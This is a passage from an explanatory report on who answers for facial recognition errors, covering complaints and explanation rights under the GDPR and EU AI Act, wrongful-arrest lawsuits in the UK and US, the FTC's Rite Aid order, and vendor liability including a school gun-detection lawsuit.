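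In the European Union, Article 85 of the AI Act adds another route, which opened on 2 August 2026. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act, including a campaign group, can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces rules on products. For now this is useful mainly for breaches of the Act's prohibitions, such as police using live recognition without authorisation, because the duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to rule on individual cases. A complaint under the GDPR is stronger because the data protection authority must investigate it as far as appropriate and report the outcome.

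### The right to an explanation

A person may obtain the data and still not understand why the system picked them out. Article 15 of the GDPR lets someone subject to a solely automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment, and the agency that assessed her gave her too little information to understand the result.

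The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed list of every step in the calculation would be enough. The agency might, for instance, tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If it believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it would have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

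Applied to a face match, the ruling suggests that a person should learn what kind of list the system compared their face with, the score, the threshold and what happened next. Telling them only that the software found a 99% similarity would explain little. British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after Brexit, though they may take them into account.

The main obstacle is that this right applies only to solely automated decisions. Facewatch says in its privacy notice that people's rights over automated decisions do not apply because its process has meaningful human involvement. If Facewatch is right, the human check removes the customer's clearest right to an explanation of the software's part in the decision. Whether it is right depends on what staff do with alerts, and customers seldom have the records to prove that staff merely obeyed them.

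Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this difficulty because it covers decisions that an operator makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person took part. The operator must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to anyone who faces legal or similarly significant effects and considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict this right, and police are likely to benefit from such restrictions. The article took effect in August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so a misidentified shopper probably cannot rely on it before 2 December 2027.

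### Challenging the police in court

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, started a court case against the Met in May 2024, three months after the stop. Within two weeks, the force asked to pause the case while it reviewed its policy, and it published a new policy that September. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* credits the case with narrowing the watchlist, which could previously include "associates" of listed people and people at "risk of harm". In December 2024, Thompson and Carlo agreed to withdraw their challenge to the old policy, and the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The court sealed the agreement on 30 April 2025. No judge ruled on whether the officers had treated Thompson lawfully.

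The claimants then challenged the new policy. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", so the rules must be public, be clear enough for people to foresee their effects, and not leave everything to the discretion of individual officers. The claimants argued that the Met could put its cameras in almost any busy place. Their expert, a professor of operational research, first estimated that police could label 85% of London as crime hotspots or access routes to them, and later put the figure at 62%, counting only roads and paths. The Met replied that only 7.6% of London was both in a hotspot and physically suitable for the cameras.

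On 21 April 2026, the judges dismissed the claim and refused to admit the expert's reports. They held that his figures concerned only one of the policy's limits, and that the policy's rules on purposes, watchlists, locations and authorisation together prevented arbitrary decisions. The claimants also thought "operational experience" was too vague a basis for identifying hotspots, but the judges understood the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, not one officer's hunch.

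The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the judges did not consider the merits of the technology. The claimants did not ask them to decide whether scanning millions of people is proportionate, meaning justified by its benefits, and they did not argue that the policy broke data protection law or the force's equality duty. Carlo complained that signs at deployments were inadequate, but the judges excluded this evidence because it concerned how officers applied the policy rather than what the policy allowed.

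The Met's commissioner responded that the court had found the force's use of live facial recognition lawful and "supported by strong safeguards", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That statement goes further than the ruling, which rejected one kind of challenge to one policy. The legal academic William Page argues on Inforrm, a media law blog, that the narrow legal challenge also left open questions about discrimination, the reuse of watchlists and permanent cameras. Thompson announced that he would appeal.

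Someone the Met wrongly stops today can therefore still argue that the stop itself was unlawful or disproportionate. A claim for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, must normally begin within three months, and a claim that police breached the person's human rights within a year. Thompson waited almost 26 months from the stop for the judgment. A campaign group and public donations supported the case, and few people could count on such help. Whether a claimant can recover damages depends on separate rules about the operator's liability.

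### After a criminal charge

A criminal defendant is in a stronger position in one respect, because prosecutors have duties to disclose evidence. The dispute is often about whether those duties cover a face search. Prosecutors can argue that the search only gave police a lead, that they will not mention it at trial and that the case rests on a witness who picked the defendant from a line-up. But the defence needs to know about the search to challenge that witness, who may have picked out a lookalike.

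Francisco Arteaga made this argument in New Jersey, where prosecutors charged him with an armed robbery committed in 2019. State analysts had found no match for the robber's picture. Detectives then sent the surveillance footage to the New York Police Department, whose search returned Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses later chose his photograph. His lawyers asked for details of the software, its error rates, the original and edited pictures, the other candidates and their scores, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but in June 2023, in *State v. Arteaga*, an appeal court ordered prosecutors to provide the material because it bore directly on the reliability of the identification and could help the defence create reasonable doubt.

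An earlier Florida case shows, by contrast, why an order of this kind matters. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a man convicted of selling drugs complained that he had not received the other pictures returned by the search that identified him. The appeal court rejected his argument because he could not show that those people resembled the seller closely enough to change the result, which he could hardly have done without the pictures. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and important enough to affect the outcome, but a defendant who has not seen the candidate list is in a poor position to prove that it qualifies.

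State laws can spare defendants from having to ask whether facial recognition was used. Washington and Colorado require agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used it on them. Maryland's 2024 law also requires prosecutors to identify the system, the databases searched and the results. The *Arteaga* ruling binds trial judges only in New Jersey, and it came after Arteaga had spent years in jail awaiting trial. Most states have no such law, so a defence lawyer who suspects that software produced a client's name has to ask for the search records, preferably before the client considers pleading guilty.

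In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose any material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. A candidate list with several plausible faces should meet that test. If the defence thinks something is missing, it can set out its case in a formal statement, normally within 28 days of the first disclosure in the Crown Court, and then ask the judge to order the prosecution to hand it over. Police do not have to disclose this material to a suspect they release without charge, so someone in Choudhury's position depends on a complaint, an access request or a civil claim to find out how the search went wrong.

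## When does the organisation using the system have to answer for an error?

Being cleared does not entitle a wrongly arrested person to compensation. In England and Wales, the police have to show that they had reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the chief constable is liable for unlawful arrests by the force's officers, so the claimant doesn't have to work out which officer was most at fault. In the United States, a federal statute of 1871, now known as Section 1983, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights, but courts apply different tests to the officer and the city, and a claimant can fail both.

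### Suing the officer

A claim for false arrest fails if the officer had probable cause, even if the person arrested was innocent. In January 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled for an officer on that ground, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). A warrant also normally protects the officer, unless he obtained it by making misleading statements or omissions, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and an honest application would not have shown probable cause.

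The officer can also claim qualified immunity, which Reason's *Florida Deputies Jailed Her for 3 Days* (2025) defines as a bar on federal civil rights claims unless they allege violations of "clearly established" law. Judges usually look for an earlier ruling on similar facts. This favours officers who use new technology, because the first people it harms have few rulings to cite. Judges don't require a precedent when the conduct was obviously unlawful.

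Officers who jail the wrong person are not always immune from being sued. In September 2025, a federal judge in Florida denied immunity to sheriff's deputies who had jailed Jennifer Heath Box for three days on another woman's warrant. The case did not involve face-matching software. The judge found many discrepancies between the two women's details and said the deputies had had plenty of time to notice them. According to the Institute for Justice's *Victory* (2025), Heath Box can also pursue her claims against the sheriff's office.

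### Alain Vizcay Osorio

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky applied these rules to a facial recognition match. The case began on 30 August 2024, when a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused because she thought his driving licence was fake. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the ruling in an Argentine legal journal, Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a clear picture of the man's face through facial recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile picture under a different name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, but the record does not explain why.

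In the pictures in the court file, Osorio and the man at the bank are both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions are different. Kilmer swore in his complaint that he had found the photograph using investigative tools and that it matched the bank's video. He did not mention facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody before getting bail. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska, where he lives.

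Osorio sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution, which covers being held on charges that lack probable cause. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the case on the written claims alone. At that stage, a judge must assume the claimant's allegations are true. Meredith refused the request on 6 November.

Meredith dealt with the warrant first. The application connected Osorio to the bank only through a reference to investigative tools and the detective's comparison of the pictures, and the rest described the crime. Meredith wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not allow an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how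 he had settled on Osorio.

Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, in which the Sixth Circuit held that failing to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith distinguished *Snyder* because nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a magistrate, and because the information had come from an FBI file, which an officer has more reason to trust than an unchecked match.

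On immunity, Kilmer argued that Osorio had not cited any case holding it unconstitutional to rely only on facial recognition. Meredith answered that existing rulings already prohibited officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and protected people from arrests obtained through recklessly false statements. He added that the violation would have been obvious even without those rulings. He imagined a detective who walks down a street with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, asks it about each passer-by and requests a warrant for the first person it picks. Any reasonable officer would know that more work was needed.

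The comparison is unfair to the software, as Meredith partly conceded by calling it probably more reliable than the toy. A match from a good algorithm is evidence, and it may often be right when the picture is as clear as the bank's. But an officer who checks nothing cannot tell which matches are wrong, and in this case a careful look at the two photographs might have been enough to show the error.

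The ruling does not bind other judges, and trial-level decisions generally do not make the law "clearly established" for later cases. If the evidence shows that Kilmer did more than Osorio alleges, he could still win immunity. Meredith set a hearing for 19 November to consider the timetable.

### Porcha Woodruff

A federal judge in Michigan had dismissed a similar claim by Porcha Woodruff the year before. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Woodruff at home over a carjacking, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for about ten hours. They later admitted she was the wrong suspect. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause.

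The main difference from Osorio's case was that a witness had identified Woodruff. The carjacking victim had picked her from a photo line-up, and the detective did not immediately know of any evidence that would have cleared her, according to Michigan Public (2025). Levy was also ruling at a later stage, on evidence both sides had gathered, so she did not have to assume that Woodruff's account was true.

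The ACLU argued that the false match tainted everything that followed (*Woodruff v. Oliver*, 2024). This argument is strong as a matter of probability, because a witness who picks out a lookalike adds little evidence. But courts normally let an officer rely on an eyewitness unless there is a reason to doubt the identification, and no appeal court has yet decided whether the search itself is such a reason.

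Together, the two decisions give detectives an unfortunate incentive, because even a poor line-up may protect them from liability. Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit, so a ruling from that court would bind both judges. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

### Suing the city

By the time Levy ruled, the detective was the only defendant, as the caption of the court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* shows. Suing a city is harder in one respect, because the claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. The Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is not liable merely because it employs the officer responsible. Poor training counts only if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights, which usually means the city ignored a pattern of similar violations.

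Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but a claim against a city normally fails if no officer violated the Constitution. Garden City, Kansas, made that argument when Mauricio Cardenas sued over his arrest in a child rape case. A court had found at a preliminary hearing that there was no probable cause to believe he had committed the crimes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas still gave judgment to both the detective and the city in 2025.

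Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver even though his tattoos set him apart from the suspect. In a motion relying on the *Monell* test, the city argued that he had not proved that any custom or policy caused the violation. According to Kamani (2026), in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the city withdrew the motion in March 2024 during negotiations, and Oliver settled that August for $110,000, so no judge decided whether his evidence was sufficient.

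### What Detroit agreed to

Robert Williams based much of his lawsuit on the department's failings. According to the ACLU of Michigan, he blamed inadequate policies, a failure to train investigators, suggestive line-ups and the software's higher rate of false matches for Black people. Woodruff was the third person to report a false accusation of this kind in Detroit, which made it harder for the city to present Williams's arrest as one detective's mistake.

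The city settled in June 2024 and paid Williams $300,000. Besides the rule against basing an arrest on only a match and a line-up, it accepted these terms:

- Officers may not hold a line-up based only on a facial recognition lead. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
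- It must audit every case since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028. Under its rules, the match and line-up that caused Woodruff's lawsuit to fail would not have been enough to arrest her.

Little is publicly known about compliance. Detroit's police report their searches weekly to a civilian board, but a count of searches doesn't show whether an investigator found independent evidence before seeking a warrant. The audit could show this for past cases, but without published results, people outside the department cannot tell how many earlier arrests would have broken the new rules, or whether anyone told the people affected.

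The settlement binds only Detroit, but it gave the public more than a larger payment would have, because $300,000 is a small sum for a big city and court-awarded damages would not have changed how officers run line-ups.

### Rite Aid

People cannot normally bring constitutional claims against a private shop, because its guards are not state officials. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead used American consumer law against Rite Aid, accusing the company of an unfair practice in a December 2023 complaint. A practice is unfair under that law if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh, so the FTC did not have to prove that a particular guard was at fault.

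Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that it failed to:

- test or even ask about the software's accuracy before using it;
- keep poor pictures out of its watchlist, which included images from security cameras, employees' phones and news reports;
- train staff adequately to recognise false matches;
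- track how often the system was wrong, or what staff did as a result.

One entry on the watchlist shows why the last failure mattered. In five days, the system raised more than 900 alerts for the same person in more than 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. Anyone who looked at the totals would have known that nearly all the alerts had to be false. A guard in one store would have seen only a few, and each might have looked plausible. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

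Rite Aid also used facial recognition disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of its stores but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more common in mainly Black and Asian areas, which would mean the company used the system more where it was more likely to be wrong.

Besides imposing the five-year ban, the order required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them. If it later used another automated biometric security system, it would have to assess and test that system, tell customers when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of an alert, and investigate their complaints. It would have to stop using the system if it could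 not control the risks.

Rite Aid settled without admitting the allegations and said it fundamentally disagreed with them. It paid no fine, and the order gave no compensation to the customers its staff had accused. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order's most detailed provisions, on how a shop should run such a system, will probably never be tested there. They still show what the regulator thought a careful operator should do.

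### Retailers in Europe and Australia

Regulators elsewhere have mostly asked whether a shop may scan its customers' faces at all.

| Retailer | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A Dutch supermarket | Formal warning from the data protection authority, 2020 | The shop had already switched the system off |
| Mercadona, a Spanish supermarket chain | Fine of €3.15 million from the data protection authority, 2021 | Mercadona paid a reduced €2.52 million and gave up its administrative appeal |
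| Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain | Breach of privacy law, Privacy Commissioner, 2024 | A tribunal overturned the main finding in February 2026 |
| Kmart, an Australian discount chain | Breach of privacy law, Privacy Commissioner, 2025 | Kmart said after the decision that it was reviewing its options for an appeal |

The Dutch supermarket argued that it needed the cameras for security. The regulator accepted that security could justify facial recognition in rare cases, such as at a nuclear power station, but thought shoplifting nowhere near serious enough. Mercadona had the narrower purpose of finding people whom courts had banned from its shops, but it scanned every customer to do so, including children.

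Bunnings scanned customers in 63 stores between 2018 and 2021 and deleted the data of people not on its list within a fraction of a second. The commissioner held that the company had still collected sensitive information from everyone who came in, without their consent. The Administrative Review Tribunal agreed that this was collection, but accepted that Bunnings reasonably believed it needed the system to deal with serious crime and violence against its staff. The tribunal upheld findings that the company had not told customers enough about the scanning. A further appeal to the Federal Court is possible only on a question of law.

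Kmart may find the tribunal's reasoning harder to rely on. To catch refund fraud, it scanned everyone who entered 28 stores, and preventing fraud is a weaker reason for doing so than protecting staff from assault.

None of these decisions depended on a false match. A shop could break European law even if it identified everyone correctly, and an Australian shop could meet the tribunal's test and still throw out the wrong customer. In the EU, a customer wrongly thrown out can claim damages from the company under the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must show actual harm as well as a breach of the law, but that the harm, which can include distress, does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Someone accused of theft in front of other shoppers should be able to meet that test, although the sum may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

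### Does the blame fall on the lowest-ranking person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. In her account, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which operators received much of the blame even though their control panel had misled them.

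The idea applies only if the person had little control and took more than a fair share of the blame.

Woodruff's case meets the second condition better than the first. After she sued, Detroit's police leaders defended the software and blamed the way police had handled the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. That response protected the technology and put the blame on a detective. But a detective decides what evidence to look for, and so has much more control than the operator of a faulty instrument. If Osorio's allegations are right, Kilmer had even more control and holding him responsible would not be scapegoating, because he accepted the match, ignored the differences between the faces and wrote the misleading complaint.

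Shop staff fit Elish's description more closely. When Sainsbury's removed Matt Arnold by mistake and cited human error, it was blaming staff who had presumably not chosen the software, its settings or their own training. Rite Aid's guards were in a similar position, but in that case the FTC acted against the company.

The organisation also tends to pay the compensation. Detroit paid Williams and Oliver, and South Wales Police paid the man wrongly arrested over stalking. Even when American officers lose in court, their employers nearly always pay. In a 2014 study of 44 of the largest American police agencies, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers had personally paid 0.02% of the money that claimants recovered in civil rights cases. An officer's career does not necessarily suffer either. Robert Dillon's lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that Jacksonville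 Beach later promoted to corporal the officer who led the investigation.

Vagle describes a different danger, the "accountability sink", in which nobody takes the blame because a department can point to a tool whose workings it cannot inspect. He notes that after Angela Lipps's release, police admitted "a few errors" but did not apologise to her. In Woodruff's lawsuit, a court ruling had a similar result. Everyone agreed that she was innocent, but the judge found that the one remaining defendant did not have to answer for the arrest.

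American law pushes responsibility towards the individual in one respect. If an officer ignores a city's sound written policy, the *Monell* test makes the city hard to sue, while the policy becomes evidence against the officer. Florence's policy treated matches only as leads, and Meredith held that it had put Kilmer on notice that he could not rely on the software alone. In Reno, where the police had no policy on facial recognition, a judge allowed Jason Killinger to add the city to his lawsuit. A city can therefore reduce its legal risk by adopting a good rule, even if it does little to enforce it. A claimant can argue that officers broke the rule so routinely that breaking it was the city's real custom, but proving this usually takes records that the police hold.

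Some model policies also include wording meant to limit how claimants can use them. A template for police departments published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a violation "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges". That wording would probably not have helped Kilmer, because Meredith used the breach of policy as evidence of what the detective knew, not as the wrong itself.

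The EU's Court of Justice has rejected this kind of defence in data protection law. In 2024, it considered a claim by a German lawyer who kept receiving advertising from the legal database company juris after he had objected to it. The company said an employee had not followed its instructions. The court held that an organisation cannot escape liability simply by showing that someone acting under its authority disobeyed. Under that rule, a shop that told its guards to check every alert would still be liable for unlawful processing by a guard who did not.

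## When does the vendor have to answer for an error?

When a shop has to compensate a customer for a wrongful stop, both may blame the software. Whether the software's vendor owes either of them anything depends on product safety, data protection, contract and compensation law. Vendors owe most of their duties to regulators and buyers, and a misidentified person can claim from the vendor only in fairly narrow circumstances.

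### The vendor's duties under the AI Act

From December 2027, a company that sells facial recognition in the EU must make human oversight possible and also manage its system's risks. Article 9 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, requires the company to identify those risks and to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Acting on every alert without comparing the pictures is a very foreseeable misuse by a guard, so the vendor has to consider that risk even if its manual forbids the practice.

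The vendor must ensure that the system is appropriately accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions, along with any known circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must also help the operator interpret the output and, where appropriate, give the system's performance for particular groups of people. An officer should be able to learn from them what a score of 93% means and how far to trust it when the face is small and in shadow, as it was in Robert Dillon's case.

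Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a remote identification system must be able to record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, which images produced a match and who checked the result. An investigator could then find out who approved a false match. The article does not require a record of the similarity score, the threshold, how long the reviewer took or the images that produced no match. Vendors can record more, but buyers will probably have to ask for it.

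A vendor with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must correct or withdraw it immediately and tell its customers. Vendors depend largely on operators to learn of errors, and operators must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so a vendor may never hear that its software led to a wrongful arrest.

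National authorities will be able to fine a vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act gives the misidentified person no right to damages.

These duties do not apply to every camera system. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not name weapon detection. Its education entry covers uses such as admissions, assessment and monitoring students during tests, and another entry covers software that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. Gun detection software that alerts a person, who then decides whether to call the police, probably falls outside both. If so, the Act would not require the vendor to supply accuracy figures or logs to a European school that bought it.

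### When an operator becomes the vendor

Under Article 25, an operator takes on all the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. For example, software that only confirms a worker's identity at a door does not count as remote identification, but a shop that used it to search for banned customers would take on a vendor's duties.

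A modification is substantial if the vendor did not foresee it in its conformity assessment, the check it must complete before selling the system, and if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. It is unclear whether lowering the threshold qualifies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, considers a similar case in which a personnel department uses the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may make the system riskier even though its code and training data stay the same. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

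If a vendor's assessment covers match thresholds of 0.60 and above, an operator can lower its threshold from 0.64 to 0.60 and stay within the assessment, but 0.56 would fall outside it. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Met's software, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 more than quadrupled the rate of false matches. That looks like a change affecting accuracy, which would make the operator the new vendor. Even if a court disagreed, the operator would probably have breached its duty to follow the vendor's instructions.

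The vendor decides how wide a range its assessment covers, and CERRE notes that this choice determines who must do a new assessment when something changes. A customer that goes outside the range becomes responsible, so a wider range leaves more of the responsibility with the vendor. Vendors could avoid the problem by not letting customers choose settings the vendor has not tested. CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how responsibility is divided, but the Act's own wording plainly leaves that division uncertain.

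A vendor's update to the algorithm can also cause errors, because an operator that keeps its old threshold may get many more false alerts. If the vendor planned the update in its original assessment, it does not have to carry out a new one, but it would still have to meet the accuracy rules. Its instructions should tell the operator to reset the threshold.

When an operator becomes the new vendor, the original one is no longer the vendor of that particular system under the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the original vendor must still give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

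That exception could tempt a company to sell general face-matching software with a clause excluding police use and leave its customers to deal with the consequences. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft guidelines do not let a vendor avoid high-risk status merely by asserting that it excludes high-risk uses. The Act also defines a system's purpose partly by the claims in the vendor's sales material.

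### Controller, processor or neither

Under the GDPR, the operator is usually the controller because it decides why and how to scan faces. A vendor that handles the images on the operator's behalf, for example by running the matching on its own servers, is a processor. A vendor that sells software for the operator's own computers and never handles the images is generally neither, so it has no GDPR duties for the matching.

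Whether a vendor is a controller or a processor depends on what it actually decides, whatever the contract calls it. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the controller must decide the essential matters, such as whose data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it, but can leave technical choices, such as which software to use, to a processor.

A vendor becomes a controller if it processes personal data for its own purposes. Clearview AI built its database by copying photographs from the internet, so it is the controller of that database even when a police officer runs the search. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it. Facewatch accepts that it is the controller for the services in its shared system. A vendor that uses its customers' footage to improve its algorithm is a controller for that use, even if it is only a processor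 for the matching.

Two organisations that decide together why and how personal data is used are joint controllers. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online clothes shop and Facebook were jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data through a "Like" button on the shop's website and sending it to Facebook. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same reasoning, a shop and a watchlist company could be jointly responsible for adding someone to a shared list, while the company alone could be responsible for sending that person's picture to other shops.

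Whether the vendor is a controller or a processor affects whom a misidentified person can sue. A controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the resulting harm unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's specific rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, the person can claim the full amount from either, and the one who pays can recover a share from the other. For police use, the compensation rule in the Law Enforcement Directive covers the controller or another competent authority and does not mention the processor.

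A vendor's role is harder to define when it sets the threshold. The threshold affects whose picture the software sends to a guard, even though setting it looks like a technical choice. An operator that accepts the default without looking at it is still a controller, because it chose to use the system. A vendor that fixes one threshold for all its customers and doesn't let them change it would be easier to describe as a joint controller, but no court has ruled on this.

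### What a contract can shift

Vendors use contracts to warn customers not to rely too heavily on their products. The standard disclaimer on Clearview's search reports describes the results as indicative, not definitive. It tells customers to do further research to verify an identity, and says that the system is not meant to be the only source of an identification or evidence in court.

Contracts also limit what the vendor has to pay. Under its standard customer agreement, Amazon provides its cloud services, including the face-comparison product Rekognition, "as is" and caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The customer must also indemnify Amazon (cover its losses) if someone else brings a claim over the customer's use of the service. Under terms like these, a shop that paid €10,000 a year and lost a €50,000 claim could recover at most €10,000,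 and only if the vendor had broken the contract.

Large buyers can negotiate better terms. Queensland's contract for its phone-detection cameras sets performance targets for the software, which the department can enforce. Some public bodies cannot agree to indemnify a vendor. American federal agencies, for example, generally may not promise to cover open-ended losses because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided.

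A disclaimer in the vendor's contract with the police does not bind a person they wrongly arrest, because that person is not a party to the contract. The vendor can still use the disclaimer to show that it told the police to look for corroboration. But a general warning that any match may be wrong gives an officer little help in judging a particular match. It also omits how often the software errs with poor pictures, which is the kind of information that Article 13 of the AI Act will require.

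### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new directive on compensation for defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product, unlike the 1985 directive it replaces. It will cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Systems sold earlier stay under the old rules. Great Britain keeps its own Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old directive.

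A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One false match would not normally be enough to show a defect, since nobody can expect facial recognition to be perfect. A claimant would have a better case if the system made more errors than the vendor had declared, or far more errors for people of one ethnic group than for others.

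The claimant's main difficulty is that the vendor holds the evidence. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, though it can protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the vendor refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

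Several other provisions rule out defences that vendors have used elsewhere. A contract cannot limit the vendor's liability towards the injured person. A third party's mistake does not reduce it either, so a vendor whose defective software produced a false match would still be liable even if a reviewer approved the match. If the vendor is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If a reseller has built another company's faulty algorithm into its product, both companies can be liable.

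The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. It does not cover wrongful detention, so a man whom guards hold for an hour without hurting him cannot claim under it for the lost time, the humiliation or a missed day's pay.

He could claim if the stop injured him, including by causing a medically recognised psychological condition. He could then recover his financial losses from that injury, and compensation for distress if national law provides for it. Two people who went through the same stop could therefore get different results if only one of them has a diagnosis.

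The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that might have filled part of this gap. Courts could have ordered vendors and operators of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that a vendor's or operator's fault had influenced the system's output. National law would have decided which kinds of harm to compensate, so the directive could have helped someone detained without injury. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Someone detained without injury now has to prove the vendor's fault under national law without these aids, or rely on the GDPR.

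### The gun that the cameras missed

A lawsuit in Nashville, Tennessee, is testing whether a vendor must pay when its software misses a gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. He killed a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's gun detection software was running on some of the school's cameras but raised no alert before the shooting.

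Antonyous Henin, whom the gunman wounded in the arm, sued Omnilert and the software's installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He accuses Omnilert of selling a defective product, failing to warn about its limits, negligently misrepresenting it and breaking Tennessee's consumer protection law. He accuses System Integrations of setting up the cameras negligently. Omnilert had not yet answered the claim in court when WPLN News covered the case in *He survived the Antioch High shooting*.

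Omnilert says publicly that the school system chose to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. The only one of these in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. That camera later flagged the guns of police officers who came to help, and Omnilert argues that this proves the system worked. This shows that the software could recognise a gun in that room, but not that it would have recognised the student's pistol.

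The school system said the gunman was too far from the cameras, which could affect who is responsible. If a camera covered him but the gun was too small for the software to recognise, the product had a limit that Omnilert should have explained. If no camera with the software could see him, responsibility depends on who decided where to use it and whether they understood the risk. Omnilert says it now recommends running the software on all suitable cameras where feasible. Henin's lawyers will presumably want to know what the company recommended in 2023, when the school system approved the $1 million contract.

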